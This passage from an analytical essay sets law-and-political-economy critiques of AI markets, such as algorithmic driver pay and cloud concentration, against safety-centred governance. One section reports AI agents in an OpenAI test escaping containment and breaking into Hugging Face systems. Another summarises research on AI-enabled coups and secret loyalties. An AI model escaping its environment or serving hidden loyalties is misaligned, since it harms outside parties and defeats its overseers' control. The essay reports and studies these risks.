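No government appears to have separated cloud computing businesses from AI model businesses, or imposed general equal-access rules on AI clouds. The largest American intervention has been the $52.7 billion in subsidies that Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022. Subsidies can strengthen companies that are already ahead, and the programme aimed for at least two clusters of chip factories but did not require different companies to run them.

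### Pay set by algorithm

More competition among AI companies would not change how a ride-hail company uses an algorithm to pay its drivers. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, spent more than eight years from 2014 among Uber and Lyft drivers who were organising for better conditions, mostly around San Francisco. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on thousands of hours at their meetings and protests, in their group chats and in interviews. She also spoke at hearings at the drivers' request.

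Algorithmic wage discrimination is Dubal's term for paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using formulas that keep changing and draw on detailed data about demand, location and each worker's behaviour. Kapczynski suspected that companies want data to work out the most each customer will pay, and Dubal worries that they can also use it to work out the least each worker will accept.

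Uber adjusts pay in several ways. Until 2022, it calculated a California driver's basic fare from time and distance, but then it switched to "Upfront Fares", which show the driver an amount but not how Uber calculated it. "Surges" raise fares in busy areas, and drivers told Dubal that the increase differs between drivers in the same place. "Quests" pay a bonus for completing a set number of rides, but offers vary between drivers and some drivers get none. Uber also decides who gets which ride, which affects hourly earnings as much as the fare does.

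One driver, Domingo, had completed 95 of the 96 rides he needed for a $100 bonus, which he planned to spend on groceries. He then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He believed the app was passing him over because it was cheaper to give the ride to someone further from a bonus. Dubal recorded the same suspicion 28 times between 2020 and 2022. Drivers warned each other by text about "fake surges", which they thought Uber displayed to lure them to places with no passengers. Many compared the work to gambling, because an occasional good fare kept them driving when their average earnings were a reason to stop.

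Law helped to create this system. California's Proposition 22, which the industry sponsored, guarantees drivers 120 per cent of the minimum wage, but only for the time they spend on a ride or on the way to one, so a driver who waited a whole shift without a fare could legally earn nothing. A drivers' group and the National Equity Atlas studied the records of 55 drivers in late 2021 and estimated average earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits.

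Dubal shows convincingly that drivers cannot predict or check their pay. She has less evidence that Uber personalises pay by estimating what each driver will accept. Uber denies setting pay by profiling individuals, and Dubal says that outsiders cannot tell whether this is true. Domingo's wait could have been bad luck. The public radio station WFDD (2023) reported on two brothers who opened the app in the same room and saw slightly different pay for nearly identical jobs, but the brothers could only guess why. Drivers who join a campaign are also likely to have more complaints than other drivers.

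Dubal's argument from Uber's gender pay gap is weaker still. A study co-written by Uber's chief economist found that women earned about 7 per cent less than men, and attributed the gap to where people drove, how experienced they were and how fast they drove. She blames the way Uber sets wages. But a simple rate per mile also rewards fast driving, so the gap does not show that Uber personalises pay.

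Many reformers want transparency, so that drivers can at least see how the system works. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiles to set pay. In Japan, according to Fordham Law News, IBM agreed to tell a union which 40 categories of data its AI used to help assess staff and decide on raises. Dubal supports these efforts but thinks they don't change the balance of power. A driver who knows the formula still cannot negotiate over it, and the company may have changed it by the time a court rules.

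She has similar doubts about cooperatives through which drivers pool their data. One cooperative, Driver's Seat, helped produce the study of the 55 drivers, but it relied on Argyle, a data broker that sells such data itself, to collect records from the apps.

Dubal therefore proposes a ban on the practice that workers could not waive by contract. In *The House Always Wins*, a post on the LPE Project's blog, she cites a precedent from the mining industry. Even when the Supreme Court was hostile to wage regulation, it let states stop mine owners who paid by weight from screening the coal before they weighed it. The objection was to how pay was calculated, regardless of how much workers earned. She also hopes that a ban would remove much of the reason to monitor workers. Viljoen would put data collection under democratic control, whereas Dubal wants people to consider ending it altogether at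 work, an aim she calls "data abolition".

The difficulty with a ban is drafting it. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* leaves open whether to forbid digital bonuses entirely or allow those offered equally to all workers. In her main text, Dubal proposes banning digital piece pay, but in a footnote she suggests that ride-hail companies might still set pay by distance, driving time, location and time of day, on top of an hourly minimum for all working time. That version would end personal bonuses, but it could leave much of the gender gap in place. Her case for a ban is still stronger than the case for relying on employee status alone because, as Equitable Growth points out, Uber could employ its drivers, pay the minimum wage and continue to personalise any pay above it.

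### Ownership without control

Owning part of an AI company does not necessarily give the owner a say in how it is run. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Public shareholders will have almost no control, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, which the seven co-founders hold through their own company, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

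The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they would not lose that vote by doing so. They lose it once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

LPE scholars do not appear to have written about the filing. The structure shows a limit of remedies that target market power, since Anthropic sells no cloud computing and structural separation would leave its founders' vote untouched. Narechania and Sitaraman discuss, in general terms, a remedy that changes who has control. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures chartered monopolies to run canals, turnpikes and banks, and restricted voting rights to give more power to customers who owned shares, which made it harder for the companies to overcharge customers. Anthropic's arrangement also separates votes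 from money, but it gives the votes to founders and trustees rather than to customers.

### Is AI a monopoly?

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that favours economic analysis of competition policy, disputes much of the case for intervention. In comments to the US Justice Department, it argues that there is no single AI market. An AI product may compete with ordinary software or human services, so a company that looks dominant among AI products may have little power over its customers.

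ICLE also doubts that data protects the companies that already have it. It argues that if better data makes a better product, calling data a barrier to entry amounts to calling competition a barrier. It found little empirical research on the question, and noted that an influential British report had cited only two empirical studies, which contradicted each other. Its best evidence is that ChatGPT had 206.7 million visitors in April 2023 while Google's chatbot had 19.5 million, even though Google and Meta had years of experience and far more data than OpenAI. ICLE concludes that keeping large technology companies out of AI would remove some of the strongest challengers to the leading start-ups.

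Events have mostly supported ICLE on models. Two companies that did not exist before 2015 were still ahead of Google in November 2026. But ICLE's argument about data does not apply to ASML's machines or the cost of a data centre. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing, and Anthropic relies on Google and Amazon. Those deals show that newcomers need the large companies, but also that a cloud company may find it profitable to supply a rival. Narechania and Sitaraman show that cloud companies have the means and the motive to favour their own models, but give few examples of this in AI. The clearest is Microsoft's threat in 2023 to cut off smaller search engines that used its search data to build their own AI tools.

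Chinese models strengthen ICLE's side. When DeepSeek matched American models with far fewer resources, Sitaraman took it as a reason to want more competition in the United States. It was also evidence against the view that only the richest companies could build a good model. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (the numbers that determine what the model does), so others can run it on their own machines. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) reports that by 3 December it led the open-weight models in one index. ICLE quotes the economist Susan Athey, who thought two or three good open models might be enough to restrain the companies that charge for theirs.

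Narechania and Sitaraman reply that anyone who wants to run an open model for millions of people still needs chips and, usually, one of the large clouds. A model's owner can also limit how others use it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, required special permission for products with more than 700 million users. A company can stop publishing its models, too. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, as some US officials believe, open models partly depend on the companies they are supposed to restrain.

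On balance, no company has a monopoly on AI models, three companies hold most of the cloud market, and parts of chipmaking are a monopoly or close to one. The case for separating cloud computing from models therefore depends more on preventing future abuse than on correcting past abuse.

### Competition or public control

LPE scholars differ over what should replace concentrated private power, though more in their proposals than in open argument. Sitaraman's blog post presents competition as the source of innovation. In *Machine Learning as a Natural Monopoly* (2022), Narechania argued that some AI markets are natural monopolies, in which one supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. In such a market, rivals would each spend money and electricity on training much the same model, so it would make more sense to accept a single supplier and regulate its prices and terms. K.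 Sabeel Rahman, who co-wrote the school's founding article, made a broader case in *The New Utilities* (2018) for regulating technology platforms as public utilities.

Narechania and Sitaraman list both approaches together. The two are compatible when applied to different layers but conflict when applied to the same one. For example, a regulator who limits what Google may charge for computing also makes building a rival cloud less attractive. Critics of competition also argue that it pushes developers to take safety risks.

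Public ownership would avoid some of these problems, but cost is a serious obstacle. In 2023 the official task force behind the National AI Research Resource asked for $2.6 billion over six years, less than a hundredth of what the largest cloud companies were expected to borrow in 2026 alone. A public service could be useful without training the most advanced models. It could serve university researchers and small companies, as Isambard-AI does for researchers, and study questions that no business would pay for. But a service of that size could not do much to lower Google's prices. To do that, a government would have to spend far more or also regulate the private clouds.

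## The critique of safety-centred governance

Sitaraman wrote in 2025 that European and American debates about regulating AI have mostly concerned safety, although market structure will also affect how AI develops. The usual result is safety-centred governance, meaning AI policy that mainly tries to find and reduce dangerous model behaviour and misuse through tests, audits and developers' safety policies. LPE scholars have written little about AI safety. Most of their objections to this kind of governance come from work on other subjects, such as social media companies and regulatory agencies, and applying those objections to dangerous models often goes further than the scholars did.

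### Does safety crowd out other problems?

One objection is that the focus on dangerous models takes attention that other problems need. Sitaraman's version is mild, since he only wants policymakers to consider markets as well. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation allied with LPE scholars, goes further in *Artificial Power* (2025). It criticises a "misplaced focus" on whether one system is good or bad and on moral puzzles about hypothetical worlds, and would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. It also thinks that talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, often has little to do with people's material lives, and that this is one reason why few people realise that the industry works against their interests.

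President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 provides some evidence for this critique. In *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by Newman, Dubal and colleagues, Dubal complains that the order offered workers only guidelines and best practices, while it called for specific regulation in areas such as national security. She wanted bans on much of the digital monitoring of employees. The share of large American companies that did such monitoring had doubled to about 60 per cent within two years. The order clearly did less for workers than for national security, but that does not show that concern about safety was the reason.

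Other evidence suggests the opposite. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) thinks well-documented harms from AI have attracted significant resources, while larger dangers, such as threats to critical infrastructure, have attracted far fewer. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias.

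By 2026, economic growth may have been displacing both concerns. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of a Canadian government task force on AI strategy says that only four of its thirty members, including the speaker, focused on safety, and that the others were there to talk about growth. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a narrower complaint that is easier to defend. It takes long-term risks seriously, but objects to making artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, the sole focus of policy.

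### Duties that conflict with a business model

Another objection is that imposing a duty of care on a company does little if the company profits from breaching it. LPE scholars first made this argument about social media. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, had proposed treating companies such as Facebook as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users like those that doctors owe their patients. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that this would encourage complacency about the companies' structural power.

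Facebook's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so it has little reason to put users first unless it gives up targeted advertising, which Balkin did not ask it to do. Khan and Pozen's *Symposium*, a summary for the LPE Project's blog, adds that a doctor needs private information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook could connect people without tracking them across the internet. Khan and Pozen conclude that many of the harms come from Facebook's business model and market dominance, which the duties Balkin proposes would leave in place.

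Balkin's idea also has defenders, as in the LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*. One answer to the point about shareholders is that directors are not allowed to break the law to enrich shareholders. A legal duty to users would limit what directors can do for shareholders, as pollution laws do.

The argument applies to some AI harms better than others. When a company sells software that monitors workers or personalises their pay, the harm is part of what the customer is buying, much as tracking is part of what Facebook sells, so a duty of care would conflict directly with the business. But no developer makes money from a model that escapes its control. Safety rules against that risk are more like those for airlines, which also seek profit, yet regulators have made them very safe without changing who owns them. Developers may still spend too little on preventing accidents,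 especially if other people bear most of the harm, but heavy penalties could correct that.

OpenAI's history gives LPE scholars a better example. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the board left. Viljoen, in the same roundtable, calls the directors the latest technologists to learn that doing good and making a profit do not combine well. She attributes their defeat to the cost of computing, which had led OpenAI to turn to Microsoft. Much of Microsoft's $10 billion investment was time on its cloud. The board had formal power to put OpenAI's mission above profit but could not enforce its decision to dismiss Altman. However, it never publicly gave a dispute about safety as its reason, so the episode is stronger evidence of the board's weakness than of safety losing to profit.

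### Regulatory managerialism

A company can also weaken a rule by controlling how it complies. *Framing Regulatory Managerialism as an Object of Study and Strategic Displacement* (Cohen and Waldman, 2023) uses the term "regulatory managerialism" for governing through firms' own compliance procedures and the techniques of business management. Agencies issue guidance when they could make binding rules, negotiate when they could sue, and hand much of their work to private organisations. Earlier scholars had noticed these practices and debated whether they were flexible or irresponsible. Cohen and Waldman think both sides paid too little attention to the management techniques and the reasoning behind them.

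Encasement uses law to stop legislatures from changing a market, while managerialism can weaken a law that a legislature has already passed. A company that writes its own risk assessment has a large say in what counts as a risk, whom to consult and when it has done enough. For *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman interviewed lawyers, engineers and privacy staff at technology companies and found a similar problem in privacy law, where compliance often produced paperwork while the companies kept designing products to collect data.

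The same techniques are now common in AI policy. *Against AI Half Measures* criticises policymakers for often equating accountability with audits, assessments and certificates. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that AI law is turning into risk regulation, which "comes with baggage". For example, regulators who take this approach tend to assume that people will use a technology and consider only how to make it less harmful. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that companies can use protective technologies to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

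Private auditors and standard-setters let an agency do more than its own budget would allow. *Reclaiming Regulatory Intermediation for the Public* accepts this but warns that public values gradually disappear from regulation as a result. *Against Regulatory Gaslighting* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, summarises the work of law professor Jodi Short, who argues that business techniques often stop working well when regulators adopt them. She also thinks that urging regulators to imitate business encourages hostility to government.

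Managerialism has serious defenders. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They would require companies to manage their own risks under regulators' supervision. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the goals, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways to meet them.

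Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his proposal is also an example of the industry helping to design its own regulation. Even so, a government that can revoke a regulator's licence has more control than one that lets companies choose any auditor. Cohen and Waldman do not simply want to return to older methods either, because regulators developed those for the harms of an industrial economy. The disagreement seems mostly about how much public power should back companies' internal procedures.

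### Beginning with power

The broadest claim is that governance should start with who holds power. Peer Zumbansen, a professor of business law at McGill University, argues that AI's "core challenge is a political one". His *AI's Democratic Challenge* (2024) criticises "AI ethics", the debate over principles for responsible AI, and does not discuss tests for dangerous models.

Companies and governments use AI to screen people who apply for jobs, loans or visas. Zumbansen thinks this deepens inequalities, and that it is harder to find out who is responsible when a private company makes the decision. He also sees this use of AI as continuing the growth of finance since the 1970s, which turned public services, and even people's health and future income, into assets. He therefore thinks the law on AI should not treat the technology separately from the economy around it. Like Kapczynski in her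 critique of Zuboff, he distrusts writers who speak of what "we" face, because AI affects communities so unequally. In humanitarian aid, for instance, data collected during a disaster often leaves out the people hit hardest.

Zumbansen calls his reflections preliminary, and they offer little guidance on what to do. He ranks AI and climate change among "the most existential challenges humanity has faced", so he can hardly think the large dangers are a distraction. AI Now has a more definite programme, which includes organising workers, opposing data centres and seeking a "zero-trust" policy. In an earlier version of that policy, from 2023, AI Now and two other groups wanted companies to prove that their systems were not harmful, which is close to what many safety advocates want.

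### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits.

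If the companies keep their promises, this will be a real change. An outside auditor may find problems that a company's staff missed or kept quiet, and a board that has read a bad report cannot later claim it didn't know about them. Because six competitors have made the same commitments, each also has less reason to fear that caution will make it fall behind.

But the accord closely fits Cohen and Waldman's description, because it relies on voluntary promises, internal controls and audits rather than binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to give the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine.

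The reported terms do not affect market structure. Nvidia can comply without changing how it decides who gets scarce chips, and Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three largest cloud companies, have not signed. The terms also give no say to workers or to people whom companies rank and monitor with AI.

This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because an agreement about dangerous models could be worth having even if it left the market alone. Critics would have to show that it replaces other measures or makes them harder to pass, and after two months there is little evidence either way. A more serious problem arises if the companies choose their own auditors, as people concerned with safety had already pointed out. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers in July 2026, proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their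 assessments. Another approach comes from accounting, where Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies after the energy company Enron collapsed.

### Dangers that do not depend on ownership

Safety advocates can reply that some dangers come from what a model can do, whoever owns it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models. The same agents would have been dangerous in a laboratory owned by a government or a cooperative. Breaking up OpenAI, or giving its users a vote, would not by itself have made the test environment secure. The break-in also makes it hard to dismiss such dangers as hypothetical, or to rely on AI Now's claim a year earlier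 that AI systems often fail at basic tasks.

An LPE scholar could answer that ownership affects how much a company spends on containment and how quickly it runs risky tests. That is plausible, but showing that commercial pressure contributed to this break-in would take evidence from inside the company.

The two sides agree more on what should happen after an incident. OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office about the break-in. LawAI contrasts this disclosure with assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for similar events. Compulsory reporting would help engineers prevent the next accident. It would also reduce companies' control over information, and that control is a large part of what Kapczynski and Cohen object to.

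### Competition and caution

Competition is a harder problem for LPE scholars. If several companies are trying to release a model first, each may lose customers by spending another month on tests. Remedies that help new companies enter the market could add to this pressure.

In a roundtable on President Biden's executive order on AI, Nikolas Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the best structure for the industry depends on which dangers matter most. In concentrated markets, companies can more easily capture their regulators and charge high prices, and a fault in one widely used system can affect everyone. With many competitors, dangerous technology spreads more easily and companies may compete by cutting quality.

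If AI posed an existential risk, he writes, government would have to restrict access to powerful models and take strict, perhaps direct, control of them. Licensing and liability rules would not be enough. If AI could not cause a catastrophe but was likely to worsen abuses of power, policymakers should insist on an open industry with many participants. At the end of 2023, he approved of the Biden administration's preference for openness but said government might have to reconsider as the technology changed.

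Guggenberger's two cases leave out the possibility that AI is dangerous in both ways. In that case, a government that restricted access to the most powerful models would hold the kind of power he wants to distribute more widely. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that AI policy is drifting in this direction and could leave the most advanced AI with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". He accepts that the security risks are real and proposes dividing control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside organisations.

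The conflict is smaller for some remedies than for others. Rules that make it easier to change cloud providers mostly help companies build ordinary products, whereas nobody can recall a powerful model once its developer has published the weights. A common safety standard would also slow the race, because no company could gain an advantage by skipping the tests. But a regulator would find it harder to enforce such a standard against many developers than against a few.

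### Safety researchers on power

Some safety researchers now study concentrated power too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do much of that work instead. A leader might deploy AI systems loyal only to him, or someone might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that other people depend on. A small group might also have exclusive access to the strongest models. The proposed remedies include auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and giving several independent parties access to the most powerful ones.

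*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, people lose that leverage, even if no individual AI system tries to seize control. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some governments funded by oil do. The argument resembles Hale's account of bargaining, in which each side's power comes from what it can withhold.

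This work shows that safety researchers do consider power, though they write mostly about future seizures or losses of power and much less about how Uber sets a driver's pay. One legal counterpart, LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes forbidding certain government uses of AI unless Congress passes a law approving the particular deployment. This is one possible answer to the question of what would restrain public power, which Kapczynski and Viljoen leave largely open.

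### Profit as a cause of danger

Other writers join the two concerns by arguing that competition for profit makes AI unsafe. Kolt says the industry overwhelmingly puts the capabilities of its systems ahead of their safety and social impact, and he does not expect the market to correct this. In *Outsourcing our future to for-profit AI*, Pistor objects to leaving the future to companies that exist to maximise shareholder value. She compares them to companies that denied the risk of climate change even though their own research had found it.

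If this is right, public development of AI could be safer as well as fairer, because no investors would be pushing for an early release. But governments would still be under pressure to stay ahead of China. Jason Jackson and JS Tan, also writing about Biden's order, point out that states want to lead in AI as well as regulate it. They add that technology executives have often invoked rivalry with other countries to resist regulation.

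Ownership also affects who can look for dangers. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a panel that only people with access to advanced chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026). A public cloud too small to lower Google's prices might still be large enough for some independent safety tests, so people worried about safety have a reason to support one.

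*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges safety advocates to form a political alliance with opponents of data centres. It counts more than 800 local groups in 49 American states and says that community opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. AI Now also recommends organising around data centres. The essay admits that these groups protest about things like water, electricity bills and noise, not about AI in the abstract. A company that paid its own power costs and built somewhere more remote could satisfy many of them and still train the same model.
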